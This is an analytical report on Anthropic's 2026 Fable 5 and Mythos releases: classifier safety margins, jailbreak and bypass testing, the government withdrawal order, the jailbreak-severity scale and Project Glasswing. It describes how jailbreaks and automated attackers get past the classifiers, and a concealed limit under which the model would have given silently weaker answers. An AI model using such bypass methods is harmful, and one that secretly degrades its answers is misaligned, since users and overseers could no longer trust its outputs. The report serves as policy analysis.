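Anthropic adds a safety margin by setting the classifier to block some requests that are probably harmless. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for danger and blocks anything above 70. A request for a working attack scores 80, but a jailbreak that lowers the score by 15 points gets it through. If Anthropic moves the cut-off to 40, that jailbreak fails, and the attacker needs one that lowers the score by at least 40 points. The classifier now also blocks requests that score between 40 and 70, most of which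 may be harmless.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. It argues that the margin limits the damage from minor jailbreaks, which get an attacker only into the band of probably harmless requests. In June, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that led to the model's temporary withdrawal, and Anthropic classed that bypass as a minor jailbreak.

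The margin makes a jailbreak harder for outsiders to judge. A researcher who gets an answer the classifier was meant to block has defeated the classifier, but Anthropic can truthfully reply that the answer was harmless. To settle the question, somebody has to check whether weaker models give the same answer. Anthropic did this for the Amazon report and found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws.

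### How hard the blocks were to get round

Almost all the launch evidence came from Anthropic. Anthropic reported in its announcement that outside researchers had spent more than 1,000 hours in a bounty programme without finding a universal jailbreak. The other outside teams it engaged had not found one for long hacking tasks either, but the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. An unnamed partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

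The partner's result is good evidence that the blocks stop novices who copy tricks from the internet, but much weaker evidence that they stop experts, who can invent new ones. For experts, the institute's progress matters more, particularly since it had found universal jailbreaks in every system covered by its 2025 report. At the end of June, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

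Anthropic also ran an automated attacker against Fable 5. The attacker had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could go back and try again whenever a classifier blocked it. Anthropic said it had not yet seen the attacker, or anyone else, succeed on more complex and realistic tasks, which does not rule out successes on simple ones.

Anthropic published more detail about the outside tests of Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs, a testing company under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours on the tests and sent more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. They did produce a working attack in four sessions, but each time a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results without Fable. If so, the restriction worked, because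 Fable gave the testers little uplift.

Another contractor, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker to ask 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It got useful information for two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

Anthropic said its tests found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1. On its draft severity scale, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives attackers abilities they lacked, works on many tasks, takes little effort to use and is easy to discover. A universal jailbreak known only to one skilled group would score lower because it is hard to discover. It might therefore not count as critical, so Anthropic's statement might not rule one out.

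These outside results reached the public through Anthropic's own documents, as did the US government's verdict. Anthropic reported in June that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, had tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." The testers had no obvious reason to accept a false account of their work, but Anthropic chose which results to include and how to describe them.

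### What legitimate users lost

Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in under 5 percent of sessions. That is still high compared with the 0.05 percent of requests that its weapons classifiers flagged in a trial on an earlier model, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because a session can contain many requests. The average includes people who never mention security or biology, whereas a biologist could expect nearly every work question to fall back.

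The biology block was so broad that it covered ordinary medical questions. The press report *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) showed Claude switching to the weaker model when a user asked basic questions about cancer. Anthropic replied that it had needed to be "overly conservative" to release Fable 5 safely.

It no longer trusted a narrow block on weapons questions because it was worried about well-funded groups seeking help with very risky research, and because its models had become better at practical science. For example, without specific training, they could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models could. That skill could help someone design a treatment or a dangerous virus.

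Blocking almost everything let Anthropic release the model to everyone else while it worked on a more precise classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months. The company rewrote the classifier's list of rules to spell out harmless uses, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. On 7 August it announced that biology fallbacks had dropped by about 85 percent in its testing.

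People with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, benefited most, along with students and clinicians. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The 85 percent reduction therefore did little for the scientists who stood to gain most from a stronger model.

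The hacking blocks first became more intrusive. At the end of June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions from these blocks.

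Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. *Made with Fable 5.1* promised about 60 percent fewer interruptions from the hacking safeguards in an average session of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that let the model search source code, the text programmers write, for flaws. Anthropic still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers often have no access to the source code. It also still blocked penetration testing, which is breaking into a system to test it, and writing working attacks.

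The old line separated flaws that other models can find from flaws that only Fable can find. The new line is easier to enforce because a classifier can usually detect whether a user has supplied source code or a compiled program. But it is only a rough guide to intent, since attackers can read the source code of open-source software, and defenders sometimes have to inspect a program whose source code they don't have.

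Anthropic also tested the classifiers on real traffic from older models, using a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less of this work than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. Anthropic applies much the same rules to Fable 5.1 as to Opus 5 and its successor, Opus 5.5. On all three, it allows searching source code but redirects penetration testing, searching compiled programs and writing attacks. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 a wider safety margin because it is better at hacking, so it blocks more defensive work than Opus 5.

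All these figures come from Anthropic, and its count of false positives leaves out some of the legitimate work that the classifier blocks. The Anthropic system card defines a false positive as a use that the classifier is "not intended to block." The classifier is intended to block penetration testing, even by authorised testers, so blocking them doesn't count as an error and would continue even if the false-positive rate fell to zero.

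There is much less outside evidence. Soon after the launch, Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had redirected his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to the weaker model. Anthropic's July list put incident response in the benign class. In September, paddo relayed a complaint from a programmer who said they had verified access for security work and still found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks. These are individual reports, and neither shows how often defensive requests are wrongly blocked.

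The one outside test of the whole product came after users complained in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. BridgeBench, a benchmarking group, reran its tests and, according to paddo, found that the model was the same as before but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's own benchmarks give a rough idea of how much the blocking affects other work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Paddo writes that none of the tasks concerned security. Anthropic said the gap came from tasks where its earlier, less precise hacking safeguards had intervened, so users of the released version may see a smaller gap.

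The exact size of the gap is uncertain. Paddo gives a standard error of about two points for each score. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The measured gap of 5.1 points is less than twice that, so chance may account for some of it.

Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, kept the same design. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model with two levels of safeguards and directs professionals to expanded verification programmes. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says that many biology and security questions still go to weaker models and gives no new false-positive figure. On a benchmark of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent and Mythos 5.2 75.3 percent. The small gap is encouraging, but the five-point gap between the 5.1 models was on a different benchmark.

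Blocked hacking requests still go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June. Fable has improved a good deal since then, so each mistaken fallback now means a larger drop in quality for the user than it did at launch, even if fallbacks have become rarer.

### The limit that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a limit on requests for help building the most advanced AI models. The limit covered work such as designing AI chips or setting up systems to train a model across many machines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company was worried about speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited such use, but the developers it most wanted to stop were the ones most willing to ignore those terms.

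The original *System Card*, a document of more than 300 pages, disclosed this limit but stated that users would not be able to see when it was operating. Fable would keep answering, but less effectively. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

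Users protested, and within two days Anthropic agreed that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as in biology and security. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company apologised for "not getting the balance right." It also warned that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to accept more false positives to keep them robust while it improved the classifiers.

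That is a serious argument for concealment. An attacker who sees a block knows immediately that the attempt failed and can try another wording, as Anthropic's automated attacker does. Under a hidden limit, the attacker gets a plausible answer and has to work out whether it is as good as it should be. If the answer is software for training a large model, checking it could require an expensive trial run.

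But this protection would also have harmed people the limit was never meant to affect. If the system misread a researcher's harmless request, the researcher would have received worse code without knowing why. They might have abandoned a sound method or concluded that Fable was bad at the task. They could not have switched to another model for that request or reported the mistake, and Anthropic relies on such reports to correct its classifiers. Outsiders would also have had no way to check the 0.03 percent estimate. Although three requests in 10,000 is few, anyone who got a poor answer about machine learning would have had reason to wonder whether their request was among them.

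Concealment probably works least well against the best-resourced targets, such as rival laboratories, which can run the same task on several models and compare the results. Ordinary users have little reason to do this. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* accepts that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction, even if they were partly commercial, but calls the hidden version a serious mistake.

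Anthropic has since made it more expensive to probe some of its visible limits. According to its help page, it tries to disrupt coordinated attacks by charging for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model writes anything. (Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.) Anthropic chose these categories because they had the lowest false-positive rates, and it doesn't charge for hacking requests blocked at the same stage. A biologist whose harmless question triggers the classifier therefore pays for the request, but can at least see that it was blocked and report the mistake.

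## The order to exclude foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic chose all the restrictions that Fable 5 had at launch. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone.

### From launch to recall and back

Anthropic released the models on 9 June 2026. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and officials had not objected. A week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Officials still had not fully developed the process in late June, according to Winnipeg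 Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

On the Thursday evening, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

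Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic did not, and at 5:21 p.m. it received an order under export controls, the rules that limit which goods and technology may go to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

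Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group of US organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, after the public had been without it for more than 18 days.

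### What a nationality check would take

Anthropic had no check on users' nationality, so it could comply with the order only by withdrawing the models. A developer can enforce a rule about who may use a model only as well as it can check who its users are. Anthropic already prohibited use from within China, but location is much easier to estimate than nationality. A network address in Ohio, for example, doesn't show whether the user is American or Canadian.

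To check nationality, Anthropic would need a document such as a passport. Many Americans don't have a passport, and an ordinary driving licence usually doesn't prove citizenship. US export rules normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so if the order followed that practice, Anthropic would also have to check some people's immigration status. It would then have to confirm that the person using the account was the person in the document, and repeat the check often enough to stop people lending or selling verified accounts.

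Business customers are harder to check because Anthropic often sees only the access key that their software uses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that controls may have to cover internal tools with a built-in model, automated agents, and any system that passes data to the model. Under the deemed export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it. A bank in New York might therefore have to identify every foreign employee and contractor who could reach Fable 5, even indirectly, and block their requests. The firm also advises customers to record when they suspended access and which model they used instead.

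Neither Anthropic nor the government published an estimate of the cost of checking users' nationality. To use invented figures, if 50 million Americans applied, each check cost $2, and the system wrongly rejected 2 percent of them, the checks would cost $100 million and 1 million people would have to appeal. At ten minutes per appeal, staff would spend about 167,000 hours on appeals. Anthropic, valued at nearly $1 trillion, could afford that, though the work inside customers' own systems would cost more. But it could not have built such a system in 90 minutes, or in the few hours between the order and the shutdown.

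Even a perfect nationality check would have cut off everyone in allied countries. Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Nationality is also an unreliable sign of intent, since the check would admit an American criminal and exclude a British security team. A foreign intelligence service could pay an American to open an account or steal an existing one, so the check would have been weakest against the foreign states that most worried the government. Withdrawing a hosted model is much harder to evade, but it cuts off every user.

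The partial return in June avoided most of this difficulty because the government approved organisations by name. Vetting a hundred organisations is far easier than checking the nationality of every member of the public.

### The dispute over severity

The government was worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, and Amazon had just found a way to bypass them. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level.

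Officials also thought Anthropic had been careless. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused the company of a "lack of seriousness" and said it could have avoided the order by moving to fix the bypass or pausing access. Nolan also relays a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

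Anthropic argued that the bypass had produced nothing dangerous. On 12 June, it said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few minor flaws that were already known. It warned that recalling models over a narrow bypass would "essentially halt" new releases by every leading developer. It then tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China, could all identify them. All eight models that Anthropic named, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could also write the same demonstration code.

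Several outside experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She said the model had given the kind of help defenders need from AI. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones.

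Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. It had more than 40 signatories by the Sunday evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and nearly 150 by the following Tuesday (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories wrote that models of this class were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws (SC Media, *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block fable access*). This claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5. Their narrower claim, that the bypass allowed only a security review of code, fits the published evidence better.

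Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's results gave attackers little extra help. It is weaker evidence about the bypass itself, because Anthropic showed the other models flaws that Amazon had already found. It also doesn't show what the same technique could have got from Fable 5 on harder targets, although Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to the model. Under the rules Anthropic published in July, writing exploits is a high-risk use that the classifiers should block, so the demonstration code was a failure of the safeguard even if the code was of little use to an attacker.

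Government tests of the safeguards gave mixed results. Anthropic reported in June that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had judged both the original and the repaired safeguards favourably. The Commerce Department's own researchers therefore thought highly of safeguards that the department's order treated as inadequate. But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's own documentation that the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

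Both results can be right, since experts may be able to bypass even the strongest available safeguards after a few days' work. Amazon's finding looks minor on the published evidence. The better argument for the order was that someone might soon find a worse bypass. But Anthropic had warned of this at launch, and the risk remained on 1 July, when the model became available again.

### What the repair changed

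Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The repair was ready within 18 days of the order, which fits the timeframe of days to weeks that Anthropic had set for its weapons classifiers in 2025. However, Fable 5 was offline throughout, so the episode doesn't show how quickly Anthropic could have made the repair while attackers were still using the model.

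The new classifier produced more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging, though Anthropic published no figure for the increase at the time. By Anthropic's account, the reported technique had only allowed routine defensive work, so blocking it prevented very little harm. Fable 5 sends the requests it blocks to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration code. An attacker can therefore still get nearly the same help unless Opus's own safeguards stop the request. The classifier's most visible benefit was that it helped persuade the government to lift the order.

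An independent test four weeks later suggested that the safeguards as a whole were strong. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated how much an attacker would need to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but less than $300 was enough to break those on either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI tested the repaired version of Fable 5, so its result can't show how much the new classifier contributed.

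Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on those models. It promised to notify officials when it found significant jailbreaks. It opened a programme for reporting jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

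### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. On 30 June, Anthropic outlined a method it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Soon afterwards it published a fuller version as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Raters score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What raters ask | Low score | High score |
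|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker models or common tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work turns the technique into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
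| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, raters can't lower the calculated level, but they can raise it, for instance when a jailbreak has no quick fix or reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software. One of Anthropic's CJS-4 examples is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

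Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe vulnerability made public in December 2021 in a free logging program that a great deal of other software relies on. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a way into a huge number of systems through a flaw that defenders did not yet know about, so the jailbreak would rate as severe. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak rates as CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the attacker gains nothing.

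This moving baseline differs from the fixed dates that OpenAI and Anthropic use for some of their risk thresholds. A model can therefore stay above its threshold while jailbreaks of it score lower as other tools catch up. If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's bypass would apparently score zero. The government could still have objected that the scale rates what a jailbreak has been shown to do, while the government was concerned about what else the model might do. The baseline also depends on other companies' safeguards. If a comparable model is easy to jailbreak, attackers can already get its help, so a bypass of Fable 5 adds less.

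Security practitioners have had similar arguments about the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* calls Anthropic's four criteria a solid foundation but criticizes them for ignoring where the model runs. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The US government's cybersecurity agency has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores, partly because the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw.

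A company that scores jailbreaks of its own model also has an interest in scoring them low. Drawing on experience running FAR.AI, Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but dispute severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. CNAS instead wants two government agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and judge its severity. One of its proposed criteria, which Anthropic's scale doesn't treat as a separate axis, is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. The government would then choose a proportionate response, ranging from a simple repair, to limiting access to verified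 users, to cutting off the public.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS. It grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*), which closely resemble three of Anthropic's axes. A shared system would reduce the risk that each company invents its own scale, but it would still come from the companies whose models it covers.

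## Release to selected partners first: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, two months before it released Fable 5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, another model with strong hacking abilities. It withheld the model from the public and offered it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain widely used software, in a staged-access programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted these organisations to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a model that could find the same flaws.

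### Who got the model, and on what terms

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes its hacking ability to its programming ability, since a model that can understand and change complicated software can also find its flaws. In tests, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for attacks in the evening and had working ones by morning.

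Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, that it was holding the model back because no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing such a model and causing severe harm.

The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but promised up to $100 million in usage credits. It also gave $4 million to groups that work on open-source security. In return, the launch partners were to use the model for defence. Anthropic would share what it learned with the rest of the industry.

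On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

### What the partners found and fixed

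By 22 May, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated as high or critical severity. Cloudflare, an internet company, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. It gave only indirect signs, such as a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks that included more than five times as many patches as usual.

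Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published much more detail. Firefox 150, released on 21 April, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In total, it fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* says that over 100 people contributed code to the effort.

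Mozilla was unusually well prepared because it had already built a system around an older public model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model has to write a test that triggers each suspected flaw, which weeds out most mistaken reports before an engineer sees them. When Mythos Preview arrived, Mozilla could swap it in. Anthropic points out that the new model found over ten times as many flaws as Opus 4.6 had found for an earlier Firefox release. But Mozilla credits its improved tools as well as the better models, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase was due to Mythos Preview.

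Results were much poorer in open-source software, where Anthropic searched for flaws itself and reported them to the maintainers, who are often volunteers. The table compares Anthropic's 22 May update with its public dashboard, last updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026). The May figures cover only flaws rated high or critical, while the November figures cover all severities and include flaws found by other Claude models.

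| Stage | 22 May, serious flaws | 2 November, all flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 (14% of those reported) | 629 (12% of those reported) |

Anthropic had expected many more patches to follow the first 75, because maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for fixing a flaw before the finder publishes it. More did follow, but Anthropic sent new reports at least as fast. In May, it wrote that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it leaves out the slow ones. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

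The size of the backlog is in dispute. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, counted only 217 fixes. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) attributes the difference to how fixes are defined. The 217 are entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, while the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. Neither number includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft make to their own products, because outsiders can't see that work.

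Many of the unfixed flaws are probably less dangerous than Anthropic's early announcements implied. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) compared Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3 percent those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic's scanner. They judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and 6 were minor, and had yet to assess the other 9.

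VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be true, but the number would also be low if a programme got flaws fixed before attackers learned of them.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic withholds the details and asks the public to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since describing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. It does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, and anyone can later check the full description against the fingerprint. This makes it hard for Anthropic to rewrite a finding afterwards, but outsiders can't judge whether the flaw is serious until Anthropic publishes the description.

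### The unauthorised users

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. It had reportedly used the model regularly for two weeks, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

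Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a contractor's computer environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. Bloomberg reported that the group did no hacking, but Anthropic has not publicly confirmed this. When Jungco described the case in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, the investigation was still open and the full extent of the access was unclear.

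The group apparently never had the model's weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access, which it could not have done with a stolen copy. But the group had two weeks with a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell, and the public learned of this access from a journalist. If a criminal group had got in the same way, it could have collected many working attacks in that time.

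David Lindner, chief information security officer at the company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. A simple calculation supports this. If each organisation has a chance r of letting an outsider in during a year, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure among n organisations is

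1 − (1 − r)^n

If r were 1 percent, a figure invented for illustration, the chance would be about 11 percent for 12 organisations, 39 percent for 50 and 87 percent for 200. The contractor was not one of the named launch partners, so a list of approved customers understates how many organisations must be secure. Anthropic can lower r with security requirements, as it did for the June group, but every new partner still adds a route for unauthorised access.

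Lindner went further and said that if a random forum had got access, China must have it too, but that is a guess. In June, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) reported that US officials suspected Chinese access to the later Mythos 5, but this was unconfirmed.

A partner can also cause concern without leaking anything. According to a press article reproduced by the office of US Rep. Liccardo, officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a South Korean telecommunications company, and considered export controls. Anthropic revoked the company's access, and the officials held off on controls until the order of 12 June.

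### GPT-5.6 Sol and the government's list

By contrast, OpenAI began its staged release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June with a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, and told the government who they were, according to the company's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, says the government went further and approved access customer by customer. OpenAI began offering the model to everyone on 9 July, after the administration had agreed to a broad release (Quartz, 2026).

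The preview lasted 13 days, which may be long enough for government experts to test a model's safeguards. Federal agencies were evaluating Sol at the time. But 13 days is too short to give defenders much of a head start, since Anthropic's average for patching one serious flaw was two weeks.

OpenAI accepted the arrangement but wrote that it did not want it to become "the long-term default." It complained that the process keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, foreign partners and the people who defend computer systems; Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off* gives the complaint at more length. OpenAI also loses sales while it waits. A security firm that Anthropic leaves off its own list can try another developer, but if the government approves the customers of every leading developer, a firm that it rejects has no comparable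 alternative.

### When a head start helps

Giving defenders a model early helps only if they finish the whole job before attackers have an equally capable one. For any particular flaw, the condition is

time to find + time to report + time to patch + time to install < time until attackers have equal capability

Attackers can get equal capability in three ways: somebody leaks the model, a developer releases a comparable one to the public, or a comparable open-weight model appears. The partners' head start ends as soon as one of these happens. The main dates for Mythos Preview were as follows.

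| Days since launch | Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 April | Launch; outsiders also get access |
| 14 | 21 April | Mozilla releases Firefox 150 |
| 63 | 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public |
| 90 | 6 July | Usual deadline for publishing a flaw found on launch day |
| 183 to 214 | 7 October to 7 November | Open-weight models catch up, if they trail by six to seven months |

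It makes more sense to treat the head start as ending on the next date than on the first day. Outsiders already had the model on the first day, which literally ended the head start, but they apparently had no wish to attack anyone and didn't publish how they got in.

Fable 5 came out 63 days after the launch. Suppose maintainers patch a flaw in 14 days and users then need 45 days to install the patch, which is roughly what the industry's disclosure rules allow. That process takes 59 days, so a flaw would be closed before Fable 5 came out only if someone found, checked and reported it within four days of the launch. The roughly 150 organisations that joined on 2 June had one week before the public release.

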